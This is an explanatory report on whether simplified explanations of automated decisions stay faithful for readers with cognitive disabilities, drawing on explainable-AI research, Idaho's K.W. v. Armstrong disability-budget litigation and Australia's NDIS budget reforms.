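# Simplified Explanations of Automated Decisions and Whether They Stay Faithful

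## Automated decisions, easy read and faithfulness

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a formula or computer model makes or largely determines. Public agencies use them to set benefits and disability budgets, as Idaho did for adults with developmental disabilities, and lenders use them to accept or refuse credit applications. An official may sign the decision letter, but the result comes from the formula or model. Some people who receive these letters have cognitive disabilities and need the reasons explained in simpler language than agencies and lenders usually use. Simplifying a reason can change it, and a person who receives the wrong reason may never notice a mistake in the decision.

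An invented case shows the difficulty. Joan has an intellectual disability and lives alone. An agency pays for her support worker, and a formula sets the weekly hours: 6 for everyone, plus 3 for each daily task the person needs help with, plus 5 if the person lives alone. Last year Joan needed help with four tasks and received 6 + 12 + 5 = 23 hours. This year the assessor called while Joan's sister was staying for a week. The assessor correctly noted that Joan had learned to cook, but wrongly noted that she now lived with a relative. The formula therefore gave her 6 + 9 + 0 = 15 hours.

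Suppose the agency has drafted two letters. The first has large print, short lines and a picture of a purse, and reads, "You will get less help. You will get 15 hours each week. This is because we have less money this year." Joan can read it, but the reason is false, since the formula doesn't use the agency's funds. The second reads, "Reassessment yielded a household composition value of 0 (previously 1) and a dependency count of 3 (previously 4), for an allocation of 15.0 hours per week." This is all true, but Joan can't understand it. It contains the mistake about her sister, which someone who knew what "household composition" meant could report in one phone call. With either letter, Joan lacks contestability, the practical ability to find an error in a decision and have it corrected.

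### Plain language and easy read

A cognitive disability is a lasting limitation in functions such as memory, attention, reasoning or language. Intellectual disability, which British services call learning disability, is one kind. People with cognitive disabilities have widely varying needs. In *Explainable AI for all*, a research roadmap on this subject, Tielman, Suárez-Figueroa and colleagues (2024) point out that an explanation suited to someone with Alzheimer's disease would not suit someone with autism. They also include people with low literacy, who may not have a cognitive disability, because so many explanations of AI are written text.

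Plain language is writing that a general audience can find, understand and use at first reading. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard for it, ISO 24495-1, in June 2023. The four principles of ISO's *Plain language* are that readers get what they need, and can easily find it, understand it and use it. ISO judges a document more by how well its readers manage with it than by readability formulas, which typically count things like word and sentence length. Experts from 25 countries wrote the standard, according to Gael Spivak, a participant, in the Government of Canada's *The ISO plain language standard* (2023). Accuracy is not one of the four principles, though a false reason is arguably not usable.

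ISO warns against confusing plain language with easy language, which serves people who have difficulty understanding what they read. Easy read, also called easy-to-read, is a form of easy language for people with intellectual disabilities. It uses short sentences and common words, usually with pictures. Its best-known European rules are in *Information for all* (2010), published by Inclusion Europe, which campaigns for people with intellectual disabilities and their families. People from eight countries wrote the rules over several meetings. Inclusion Europe asks writers to put one idea in each sentence, explain difficult words where they appear, place images beside the text, and always involve people with intellectual disabilities in the work. AbilityNet's *What is Easy Read?* (2025), a British guide, places easy read at one end of a spectrum, with standard text at the other and plain language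 in between.

Easy read does not reach everyone with an intellectual disability. Sieghart and colleagues (2026), who study the design of websites and apps for easy-read users, describe those users as people who can read at a basic level. Others need a recording, a film or a person to go through the text with them. The easy-read label also guarantees little. AbilityNet notes that no legal standard binds the people who produce easy read. Šveřepa and El Amrani, Inclusion Europe's chief executive and one of its easy-to-read editors, complain in *We want to understand the world we live in* of texts that carry the easy-to-read logo but follow hardly any of the rules. Some easy versions only announce that a document exists, without giving its contents. Others appear later than the original, so their readers have less time to respond before a deadline. A late explanation could therefore be useless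 to someone who has a fixed number of days to appeal.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the system did to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers on language software often confused the two, and that this was dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. Joan's letter about money is also plausible but unfaithful. Agencies do run short of money, so Joan has no reason to doubt the letter and does not ring to ask about it.

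Readers' reactions cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help readers make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary program that highlights parts of a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights go with right answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the program works.

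Faithfulness therefore has to be tested against the system itself, for instance by removing the inputs an explanation names and seeing whether the output changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) keeps Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions and adds that a check must be able to refute the explanation. Some explanation methods fail such a check because they produce the same explanations even after researchers replace the model's learned numbers with random ones.

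An explanation can also fall short in soundness, the extent to which its statements about the system are true, or in completeness, the extent to which it covers everything that affected the output. "You get fewer hours because you can cook now" is sound, since the cooking entry lost Joan 3 hours. But it is badly incomplete, because it omits the entry about her sister, which lost her 5 hours and was the one to challenge. A letter that listed the cooking, the sister and the agency's finances would be complete but partly unsound. Simplifying an explanation almost always makes it less complete, but need not make it less sound.

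Whether an explanation is faithful doesn't depend on whether the decision was right. "We wrote down that you live with your sister" faithfully explains a wrong decision, which is why Joan could use it. If her sister had moved in for good, 15 hours would have been correct under the rules, but the letter about money would still have been unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg want methods that explain a model's wrong outputs as well as its right ones. They advise against grading an explanation by the reasons a person would have given, because that measures plausibility.

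They also think it pointless to demand perfect faithfulness. An explanation approximates what the model did, so it loses information by definition, and a critic can always find some input for which the explanation and the model differ. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking when an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. If the purpose is an appeal, it seems the explanation must include at least the entries that the person might be able to prove wrong.

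Software can produce the material for an explanation in several ways, and two matter most for decisions about people: feature attribution and counterfactuals. Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. With last year's record as the baseline, Joan's loss of 8 hours is divided into −5 for her household and −3 for cooking. SHAP is the best-known family of such methods and LIME is a common alternative. Tielman and colleagues explain that both approximate a model's behaviour without access to its internal workings. A counterfactual states how the output would differ if an input had been different: "If you lived alone, you would get 20 hours." Tielman and colleagues give a plain-language example for a loan applicant: approval would be more likely with a co-signer whose credit rating is over 750.

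### Four stages between the calculation and the reader

Any explanation that reaches a person has passed through four stages. In Joan's case they might look like this:

1. What the system computed: 6 + 9 + 0 = 15 hours.
2. What an explanation method extracts: household −5, cooking −3.
3. What the text states: "You get fewer hours. We think you live with your sister. You can cook now."
4. What the reader understands: perhaps that her sister must now do the support worker's job.

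When the formula is as simple as Joan's, the extracted reasons can capture the whole calculation. This is harder with models that learn from data. Suppose the agency used a model that added 8 hours only for people who both live alone and cannot cook. Joan's record has changed on both points, so she loses all 8. SHAP averages the effect of each change over the different orders in which the changes could happen, so it would assign −4 to each. Correcting the entry about the sister would bring back no hours, because Joan can still cook, but her helper would naturally take the −4 to mean that it would bring back 4. Both numbers are right by SHAP's own definition, but they don't show that the 8 hours depend on meeting both conditions.

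More can be lost when someone turns the extracted reasons into easy read text. Inclusion Europe tells writers to avoid percentages and big numbers and to use words like "few" and "many". That is sensible advice for most leaflets, but it blurs the difference between a reason that decided the outcome and one that barely mattered. Writers should also give people all the information they need and no more, so somebody has to choose among the reasons, and that person may not know which entry the reader could disprove. The preference for the present tense can also do harm. Changing "In March our assessor wrote that you lived with your sister" to "You live with your sister" presents a record that might be wrong as a fact. AbilityNet warns anyone who turns a text into easy read that choosing what to leave out and what to treat as the main point will "inevitably change the document".

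The reasons can even change entirely from one version to another. Tielman and colleagues illustrate their levels of language with a system that predicts heart attacks. The plain-language explanation, for an ordinary user, gives high blood pressure as the reason for a high risk. The technical explanation, for a medical expert, gives the type of chest pain and a feature of the heart trace, with a probability of 89%. The model may well have used all three factors. But a patient who wanted to question the prediction would be checking a different fact from the one the doctor saw, and couldn't tell this from the plain version.

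Readers don't always read the whole text. A participant in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), which did not study people with cognitive disabilities, remarked that users often skip long texts and read only the first sentence. Readers also draw conclusions that go beyond what an explanation covers. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study with 316 adults on explanations of credit decisions, tries to correct such conclusions through conversation. Joan's idea about her sister's duties would be one of them.

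A test at one stage doesn't check the others. A comprehension quiz compares the text with the reader's understanding of it, and Joan would get full marks on the letter about money. Tests of faithfulness usually compare the extracted reasons with the model, and the unreadable letter would pass those easily. To find out whether Joan has the actual reason, someone would have to trace it from the formula to her understanding.

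### The roadmap and the missing studies

Tielman and colleagues come closest to setting out that task for readers with cognitive disabilities. They organise the research around three questions: how explainable a system should be, what level of understanding the user can reach and with what type of explanation, and how to build a system that can generate that explanation. They compare the problem to a pole vault, in which the required level of understanding is the height of the bar, the user is the vaulter, the explanation is the pole and the AI system is the pole's manufacturer. The required level depends on the stakes, so a system that recommends songs needs to explain less than one that recommends medical treatment. Even the best possible explanation may not bring a particular user to that level.

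They distinguish five levels of language for the text: technical language, simplified technical language, standard language, plain language and easy-to-read language. They also add caregivers, meaning relatives or professionals who help a person decide, to the users a system might have to write for. In one of their two scenarios, John, who has an intellectual disability, uses an app that advises him on food. The app produces three explanations of its privacy settings, one each for John, his family and his doctors, and it warns John when a point is hard to explain so that he can ask for help.

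Their other scenario is about faithfulness. Mary, a student with a reading disability, visits a museum with a talking guide that simplifies its descriptions. The easy version is sometimes slightly wrong, so when the guide detects a possible error, it warns Mary and offers her the original. That is honest and probably sufficient for a museum, but it assumes that the system can detect its own distortions and that Mary can follow the original. Joan could not follow hers, the letter about household composition, so she would still depend on a helper. Helpers are often the right answer, and John wants his. But a right of appeal that a person can use only through somebody else is weaker than one they can use alone, and some people have nobody to ask.

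Tielman and colleagues reviewed the literature but ran no experiment and collected no data of their own. They found a lack of real-world studies of explainable AI for people with cognitive disabilities. They attribute this partly to engineers who work on explanations seldom knowing these users, while the researchers who do usually don't understand how AI works.

Little has changed since. Part of the problem is that researchers rarely test explanations of AI on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128, or 0.7%, reported a study with people. Their keyword search may have missed some, but they calculate that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. Many of the 128 asked participants little more than whether they found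 the explanation explainable. Suh and colleagues compare an untested explanation to a signal sent into a void, because nobody has confirmed that anyone received and understood it.

Disabled people are even rarer among the participants. In *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?*, Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 79 evaluations with users from 2019 to 2024. One included people who reported some visual impairment, and none included people with any other disability. The most popular methods, SHAP and LIME, appeared in 33 and 30 of the papers, but neither was tested with readers like Joan in any of them.

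Several other surveys looked specifically for work on accessible explanations:

- Nwokoye, Peixoto and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Accessible Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research*, screened 727 papers and kept four.
- Choudhury (2026), in *The Perceptual Gap*, filtered close to 3,000 accessibility papers from four leading venues and found five that dealt with the subject, then added five from elsewhere.
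- *The Medicalization Gap in Accessible Explainable AI* (2026) counted 76 papers that used explainable AI to diagnose or study disabled people and one that designed explanations for them.

Nwokoye and colleagues focused mainly on sight loss, and Choudhury on sight and hearing, so neither survey is a thorough search for work on cognitive disability. The count by Peixoto and colleagues is better evidence because it would have included participants with any disability.

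Almost nobody has yet given people with cognitive disabilities a simplified explanation of an AI decision and checked what they understood, let alone whether they could challenge the decision. The closest study is *From Dyad to Triad* (2026), which used video to help stroke survivors with language and cognitive difficulties describe what they would want an AI system for rehabilitation to explain. This is useful groundwork, but it concerns exercise and recovery, and it didn't test whether people could use an explanation to find a mistake.

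The evidence therefore comes from two separate groups of participants. People with intellectual disabilities have taken part in trials of easy read, mostly on texts unrelated to algorithms. Experiments on explanations of AI have mostly recruited professionals, students and online workers. *See What I Mean?* (2025) did more than most to include disabled people. Of its 455 participants, 78 reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness. About two thirds of all participants held a bachelor's degree.

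## Idaho's disability budgets and the letters that explained them

On 1 July 2011 the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare sent letters to adults with developmental disabilities, saying how much the state would spend on their care in the coming year. Some had lost thousands of dollars, and the letters did not explain why. In January 2012 a group of them sued the department's director, Richard Armstrong, in K.W. v. Armstrong. The department at first called the reasons for the cuts trade secrets and refused to disclose its formula, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs. Between 2012 and 2016 a federal judge compared three versions of the letter with the calculation behind them and rejected all three.

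The budgets were automated decisions made with a formula rather than a modern AI model. The department's staff derived the formula using regression, a statistical method for estimating from past cases how much money went with each characteristic, such as needing help to wash. The result was a list of dollar amounts and rules for combining them, which anyone with a spreadsheet could apply. Even so, a US Senate committee featured the case at a hearing on AI in government in 2023, as the ACLU of Idaho noted that year. A formula like this is far easier to explain than a modern AI model, so the budgets should have been easy to explain in Idaho's letters.

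### How the formula set a budget

The money came from Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Medicaid lets states pay for home care for people who would otherwise qualify for an institution. About 3,600 adults took part in Idaho's scheme. Each year an assessor visited the person and a "respondent", typically a guardian or relative, and filled in a six-page form about the person's disability, living situation and need for help. For example, the assessor rated the person's use of the toilet as "independent", "supervision", "assistance" or "total support". The assessor then copied the answers into a spreadsheet, and the software assigned a dollar amount to each.

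In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2012), Chief Judge B. Lynn Winmill followed the calculation for a plaintiff known as K.C. The software started from a fixed sum, the constant, of $24,476.75. It subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation:

$24,476.75 − $3,190.68 + $8,881.87 = $30,167.94

Further additions and subtractions followed until the software reached her budget for the year.

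A list of these items would faithfully explain the budget, but it would not explain a cut. K.C.'s age lowered her budget by $3,190.68, but it may have lowered it by about as much the year before. Finding out why a budget fell requires comparing two years' calculations. The department's software did not do this, because it produced each letter from a single year's record.

There was also a rule about large changes. Besides the main figure, the software calculated a lower and an upper figure for each person. If the main figure differed from last year's budget by more than 25%, the department used the upper figure after a fall and the lower figure after a rise. Its letter gave the example of a person with a main figure of $40,800, a lower figure of $24,000 and an upper figure of $57,600. The result depended on what the person had received the year before:

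| Last year's budget | Difference from $40,800 | This year's budget |
|---|---|---|
| $62,000 | −34% | $57,600 |
| $52,000 | −22% | $40,800 |
| $32,000 | +28% | $24,000 |

The assessed needs are the same in every row, yet last year's budget can move this year's up or down by $16,800. The department printed the example in the bottom row without comment, but it is very odd. The formula puts this person's needs at $8,800 more than last year's budget, and the department pays $8,000 less than last year's budget. If the assessor had recorded slightly milder needs and the main figure had come to $40,000, the rise would have been exactly 25% and the person would have received the full amount.

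### The first letter and the 2012 order

The first letter cited Idaho's legal code, stated that a formula had used the answers on the person's form, and gave the budget amount. It came with copies of the completed form and the spreadsheet. The letter gave no reason for any change and had no space for an assessor to write one. The department argued that people could work out the reason by comparing this year's papers with last year's.

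Federal judge Winmill tried to work out from the papers of a plaintiff called K.S. why the plaintiff's budget had fallen by about a fifth, from $42,887.07 to $34,218.66. He could not, although the papers recorded the calculation line by line and he was far better equipped to read them than the plaintiff. Nothing about K.S.'s condition or needs seemed to have changed, but the layout of the form had, which made the comparison harder. The department might also have changed what it allowed for the constant, nursing, medication or transport, but the judge could not tell from the spreadsheets. The department offered no rebuttal.

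Two legal rules applied to the letter. A Medicaid regulation requires such a notice to contain the reasons for the intended action. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court held that people about to lose welfare benefits must receive reasons detailed enough for them to challenge both the facts behind the decision and how the agency applied its rules to those facts. Winmill concluded that the law requires an explanation for any change in a budget, because without one the right to challenge the change is badly weakened, "if not meaningless".

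The department objected that it would need two more analysts, at $131,600 a year, and that a database able to retrieve earlier years' records could cost millions of dollars. Winmill replied that the department had overestimated what the plaintiffs wanted, which was a brief explanation, not a "ready-made defense" for their lawsuit. He relied on a former assessor, Laurel Larsen, who had testified that an assessor already knows which answers have changed since last year and why, and could write this down in 30 minutes or less. Her example was a note that a named guardian had reported that the participant could now do laundry with supervision.

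Larsen's note would not have been enough by itself, because assessors recorded needs and the department did not expect them to know the dollar amounts or any changes to the rules. If Medicaid began to pay less for hearing loss, a person with hearing loss could lose money even if every answer on the form stayed the same. The district court therefore required the letter to summarise any changes that had affected the budget, whether in the person's condition or circumstances or in the system, including new dollar amounts, a new formula or a move to the upper or lower figure under the 25% rule. Assessors could write the summary of changes in the person's condition or circumstances, and officials could write the summary of changes in the system.

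### Three short reasons compared with the formula

The department never wrote an easy read version of these reasons, but it is possible to see how one might have gone wrong. The following sentences are illustrations, with invented amounts:

- "You will get less money because your needs have changed."
- "You will get less money because we changed our rules."
- "You will get $8,000 less. $3,000 is because your brother told us you need less help to wash. $5,000 is because we changed our rules. We now pay less for travel."

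The statement "Your needs have changed" is true only if the formula used an answer about the person's needs and that answer changed. It would probably have been false for K.S., and it would be false for someone who lost money only because they were a year older, since the formula included age. It would be misleading for the person in the bottom row of the department's example, because their assessed needs had gone up. Even when the statement is true, the reader can't tell from it which answer to check.

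"We changed our rules" may well have been true for K.S., but it could discourage a reader from making a worthwhile appeal. Medicaid regulations allow a state to refuse a hearing if the only issue is a change in the law that automatically affects some or all recipients. Someone who received this sentence, or a helper who knew the regulation, might sensibly decide not to appeal. If an assessor had also ticked the wrong box, the explanation would be true but would omit the error worth appealing, and nobody would find out.

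The version with amounts is longer but still easy to read. It shows which answer changed, who supplied it and how much money depends on it. It goes against Inclusion Europe's advice to avoid big numbers, but without the amounts a reader could use an appeal on a change worth $50.

When an answer and a price have both changed, the amount attributed to the answer depends on which year's prices are used. Suppose that last year the formula allowed $3,000 for "assistance" with washing and $1,000 for "supervision", and that this year it allows $2,400 and $900. If an assessor moves someone from "assistance" to "supervision", the allowance falls by $2,100, from $3,000 to $900. The changed answer accounts for $2,000 of this at last year's prices and $1,500 at this year's. SHAP, which averages over the possible orders of the two changes, would give $1,750. All three figures are defensible, but only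 $1,500 matches what the person would recover by proving that she still needs assistance. A letter meant for appeals should therefore use this year's prices, which makes the amount a counterfactual: "If you still need this help, you should get $1,500 more."

Even that sentence could be false where the 25% rule applied, because correcting one answer might move the person to a different figure. The rule would need its own explanation, which for the person in the bottom row might be: "You need more help this year. Our sum came to $40,800. That is a lot more than last year. We have a rule about big changes. The rule says you get $24,000." This explanation is simple and faithful. It also makes the rule look indefensible, and readers are entitled to see that.

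### The second letter and the appeal

The department's second letter was much plainer. Under the heading "Why Your Budget Has Changed", it attributed the change to a combination of four things: changes in the person's answers on the form, their scores on a test of independent behaviour, the budget tool, and Idaho law. The assessor could tick a box to show which test score had mattered. The letter also said that the department had added or changed several variables in the budget tool, including "living situation".

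Winmill rejected this letter in March 2014, in *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*, an order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho. He found that it only listed several factors that might have affected the budget, without identifying which ones had. The list was nearly the same for everyone, and K.S. would have learned almost nothing from it. This time the department had attached the answers for both years, but it admitted that the formula did not use every answer, so a person who compared the two forms could find a difference that had no effect on the money. Winmill held that the department was responsible for working out the reasons and could not leave that to the participants.

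He accepted that a standard letter can sometimes be enough. In an earlier case, an appeals court had approved a short notice that gave little reason beyond a change in federal law that affected everyone at once. Idaho's letter was for people whose own assessments had changed, so it had to be individual. As a model he cited Ortiz v. Eichler, in which another appeals court had upheld an order requiring notices to explain the decision individually and "in terms comprehensible to the claimant", and to include the calculations. Under that order, an agency could not offer clarity in place of detail, or the reverse.

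The district court also described how the cuts would affect people. K.S. was 34, had Down's syndrome and heart failure, and had an assessed functional age of 3 years and 8 months. The cut would end or greatly reduce K.S.'s participation in the community programmes where K.S. met other people. B.B., who was 26, could do his part-time job only with a job coach, which cost $13,650 a year, and the department had cut his budget by 27%. Winmill had already frozen the original plaintiffs' budgets at their level before July 2011. He extended this injunction to everyone in the programme, which the department estimated would cost about $16.4 million.

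The department appealed, arguing that it had reduced only budgets and that the duty to give reasons applied to reductions in services. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed in June 2015. Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a summary of the ruling, reports that the judges treated the calculation of a lower budget as an action that requires notice and reasons, because it leads to fewer services. They upheld the injunction, although they had no jurisdiction to review the rejection of the second letter. Under the ruling, an agency must give reasons when it lowers the budget, not later when an official refuses a particular service, by which time the formula has already settled how much there is to spend.

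### An unreliable tool and readers without help

*K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho on 28 March 2016, describes what the plaintiffs found when they examined how the department built the formula. The department had begun with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010. It threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Hundreds more had Medicaid numbers that matched nobody in the department's systems, and one listed a budget of $24 million. The software could use 733 records, about one in five. One region of the state had far fewer records than its size warranted.

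The department answered that 733 records were enough for a statistically sound result. Winmill thought so many known errors pointed to unknown ones and to poor quality control. The department knew it should recalibrate the tool every year but had not done so, and it had never checked how many people received too little. Its own staff estimated that the budgets were inadequate for up to 10% or 15% of participants, which is several hundred people. The department pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but an average cannot show that the people with the greatest needs have enough.

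At one time people could ask an official to reconsider their budget, and 62% of the reconsidered budgets rose. Human reviewers therefore often disagreed with the formula, but 62% is not its error rate, since people with low budgets were presumably the most likely to ask. The state had since dropped this step.

With a faithful explanation, several hundred people would have learned exactly how a poor formula had set their budgets too low, but neither the formula nor the budgets would have changed. To get more money they had to appeal, and the appeal process was also flawed. A manager would raise a budget only to protect a person's "health and safety", a phrase that neither the legislature nor the department had defined. If the manager refused, the person learned of the refusal but not the reasons for it. The next step was a hearing, where the officer could send the case back but could not change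 the budget.

Penny Klossner, a service coordinator, testified that most of her clients could not read the budget notice, almost none could complete the request for a hearing, and none could prepare a case without a lot of help. The hearing usually took two to four hours, after many hours of collecting documents. This is one professional's account of her own clients, not a reading test, but the department did not really dispute it. Its programme manager, Jean Christensen, said that the department didn't expect people with developmental disabilities to read the notices "in isolation", and that they had guardians and planning teams to help them.

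According to the district court, almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and 859 people had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them. In 2009 the department had removed the rule under which it paid coordinators to argue for a client's unmet needs, so anyone who helped with an appeal was unpaid. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked Christensen how the department made sure that people with no family, guardian or willing volunteer could appeal, she answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

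Winmill used the test from Mathews v. Eldridge, a 1976 Supreme Court decision, to decide how much protection was due. The test weighs the importance of what a person may lose, the risk of a mistaken loss and the value of further safeguards, and the burden on the government. The participants could lose the care that kept them out of institutions, and the tool often made mistakes. Winmill quoted a remark in Goldberg that appealing takes tenacity and ability "which few dependent people have". He ruled that an explanation means little to a disabled person who has to appeal alone, and that the department could not assume someone would volunteer to help. The department had to have a commitment from a competent person to help before it reviewed an appeal or confirmed a cut.

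Neither safeguard would have worked without the other. Larsen's note about the laundry would not have helped someone who could not read it and had nobody to ask. Even a devoted helper who had only the first letter would have been in the same position as the judge with K.S.'s spreadsheets.

Winmill also rejected the department's third letter, though it came close to being acceptable. It had space for the assessor to write which answers had changed, and a box marked "The assessor observed or verified this change". The problem was the word "verified", because an assessor might tick the box after seeing a man dress himself or because somebody else had said that he could. In the second case, the man would not know whose statement had reduced his budget and could not dispute it. Winmill suggested separate boxes for what the assessor saw and what the assessor verified, with a compulsory note explaining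 how. In an easy read letter, that would mean writing "Your sister told us you can get dressed by yourself" rather than "You can get dressed by yourself", so that the reader knows whom to contact.

He ordered the department to produce four plans within 90 days: to improve and regularly test the tool, to define "health and safety", to find every participant a helper before a review, and to let participants see and use the scoring booklet from the behaviour test. Assessors copied scores by hand from the booklet onto worksheets and added them up, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The department had barred the booklet from hearings because the publisher held the copyright, so participants could hardly prove a mistake in it.

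### The letter both sides agreed on

The two sides settled the claims about the system later that year. Their *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2016), filed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, committed the department to replacing the budget tool, and the court approved the agreement in January 2017. Until a new system was ready, the department would keep calculating budgets with the old tool but give each person at least their highest budget since July 2011.

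The agreement also contained a fourth letter. Its main page explains the reasons in a table, with a row for each answer that affected the budget and columns for last year's answer, this year's answer, the effect on the budget and the source of the change. It also names the person who answered the assessor's questions. A separate line covers any move between the lower, middle and upper figures. If Joan's agency had used such a table, she or her support worker could have quickly found the entry about her sister.

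This letter is closer to plain language than to easy read. Its sentences are mostly short, but it comes with 18 pages of attachments. To see how far a budget would have moved without the 25% rule, the reader has to subtract last year's budget from this year's middle figure, divide by last year's budget and multiply by 100. The cover sheet describes the rule in friendlier words than before, but they are not quite accurate. It says that the levels stop a budget from jumping too far up or down, and that someone whose budget jumps up gets the lower level "to lessen the increase". In the department's earlier example, the lower level turned an increase from $32,000 into a cut to $24,000. The cover sheet's explanation describes the rule's purpose, but it would baffle a reader whose budget was cut this way.

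The provisions on helpers are more detailed than those on language. A participant can choose anyone as a "suitable representative", or decline help and act alone. If a participant wants a helper and has none, the department must suspend the appeal and help find one. It pays a trained coordinator for up to eight hours' work on an appeal, or longer if the case reasonably requires it. It funds free training and a telephone line for helpers, and it cannot send a lawyer to a hearing unless the participant's side has one. Under the settlement, other letters and forms should have "clear language and layout" suited to the participants, but the department does not have to test the budget letter on any of them. The department agreed to ask participants about appeals and helpers each year, but not whether they understood the letter.

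Both sides have also written simple accounts of the lawsuit for participants. The ACLU of Idaho's *Questions and Answers about the Idaho adult DD class action lawsuit* restates the order to define "health and safety" as a plan to specify "what you need to show to increase your budget". This wording is easier to read than the original and keeps the part that a participant can use. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* says that "Medicaid was asked by the court" to make changes, although the court had ordered them. "Asked" is no easier to read than "told", and it makes the department's duty sound optional.

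### The secret manual and the wait for a new system

The department chose the Supports Intensity Scale, or SIS-A, for its new system. An assessor goes through 49 activities with the participant and rates each from 0 to 4 on the type of support needed, how often it is needed, and for how long each day. The assessor and participant are supposed to agree on every rating. The ratings determine the person's support level, and the budget is the cost of the services that people at that level with the same living arrangements are likely to use. This method replaces the long sum of positive and negative items and is arguably easier to explain.

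The assessors' instructions are in a manual owned by the scale's publisher, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities. The plaintiffs' lawyers wanted participants whose budgets were cut to be able to see the manual on request. The publisher refused to allow this under any circumstances, although it sold the manual on its website, and in April 2023 it gave notice that it would not renew Idaho's contract to use the scale. The department asked the court to keep the manual from participants. It argued that its new budget letter gave them enough information because it would include a "Family Friendly Report" with every item, the rating given and the key to the ratings.

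In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (August 2023), Magistrate Judge Candy Dale of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho wrote that without the assessors' manual, the assessment would remain "a black box for participants", who would see its inputs and results but not how one led to the other. For an activity such as "interacting with community members", only the manual told the assessor what to consider before choosing a rating. A participant might see that the assessor had given a 2 but have no way to show that it should have been a 3. Dale held that due process may require giving a person all or part of the manual once they have received notice of a budget cut, but she did not order the department to send it to everyone. She suggested that independent assessors with access to the manual might help people with appeals instead.

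The department's report might well have been simple, and faithful about how the ratings became a budget. The dispute was about the earlier step of turning facts about a person's life into ratings, which is also where the mistake about Joan's sister arose. An explanation that begins with the recorded answers will not reveal such mistakes unless it also includes the source of those answers.

The department had promised a new system by June 2022 and missed the date. The plaintiffs accuse it of stalling and of taking a chance on a secret assessment. The department says it has substantially complied and that unforeseen problems got in the way, according to a later order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho. In November 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who works with both sides to choose and introduce a new tool. The two sides had picked Ruby Moore,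 who has worked with disabled people for almost 50 years and planned to travel around Idaho to hear participants' views, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

In November 2025 the ACLU of Idaho reported that the state had still not introduced a fair system. In March 2026 a committee of the Idaho Legislature (2026) received an account that attributes the delay to new concerns the plaintiffs' lawyers raised in the spring of 2022. Under the terms agreed in 2016, the old tool keeps producing budgets until its replacement is ready, and the department raises any budget that is below the person's highest since July 2011.

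## Australia's disability scheme and budgets set by assessment

Australia is also changing how it sets disability budgets, in a scheme that serves about 200 times as many people as Idaho's programme. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. It costs more than A$50 billion a year and had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026), a Parliamentary Library briefing for members of Parliament. The government wants to slow the growth in cost and has forecast savings of A$37.8 billion over four years. Parliament passed a law for this purpose on 19 August 2026, and the Governor-General signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026).

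The law affects budgets in two ways. In 2027 the National Disability Insurance Agency, which runs the scheme, will start to calculate budgets from a standard assessment. In the meantime a minister can reduce parts of existing budgets by a percentage, and these reductions began on 1 October 2026. Somebody whose budget falls needs to know which of the two caused it, because the ways of challenging them differ.

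Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) goes through the law clause by clause. The Senate made further amendments on 18 August, which are the subject of the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). Together they give this timetable:

| Date | Change | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
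| 27 August 2026 | The agency may let computer programs take some decisions | In force |
| 1 October 2026 | Percentage reductions begin, for new and reassessed plans | In force |
| 1 December 2026 | Claims for payment must arrive within 90 days of the support | In force |
| 1 February 2027 | Reductions reach plans that renew automatically | Planned |
| 1 April 2027 | The agency begins to calculate budgets from the new assessment | Planned |
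| 1 January 2028 | A standard assessment helps decide who can join the scheme | Planned |

### From an assessment to a budget

At present an official decides which supports are "reasonable and necessary" for a person and funds them item by item. Under the new system, an assessor will interview the person using version 6 of the I-CAN, the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs. A budget method will then turn the results into money. Parliament of Australia describes what the method may contain, which suggests the following steps:

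1. The assessor writes a report on the person's support needs. The I-CAN describes these needs without reference to the supports that the scheme funds.
2. The method translates the needs into kinds of support and finds the person's level of need for each.
3. It gives each level an amount of money, often through a formula. The amount may be more or less than the support actually costs.
4. It applies any maximum, for example on home modifications.
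5. An official approves a plan with the resulting budget.

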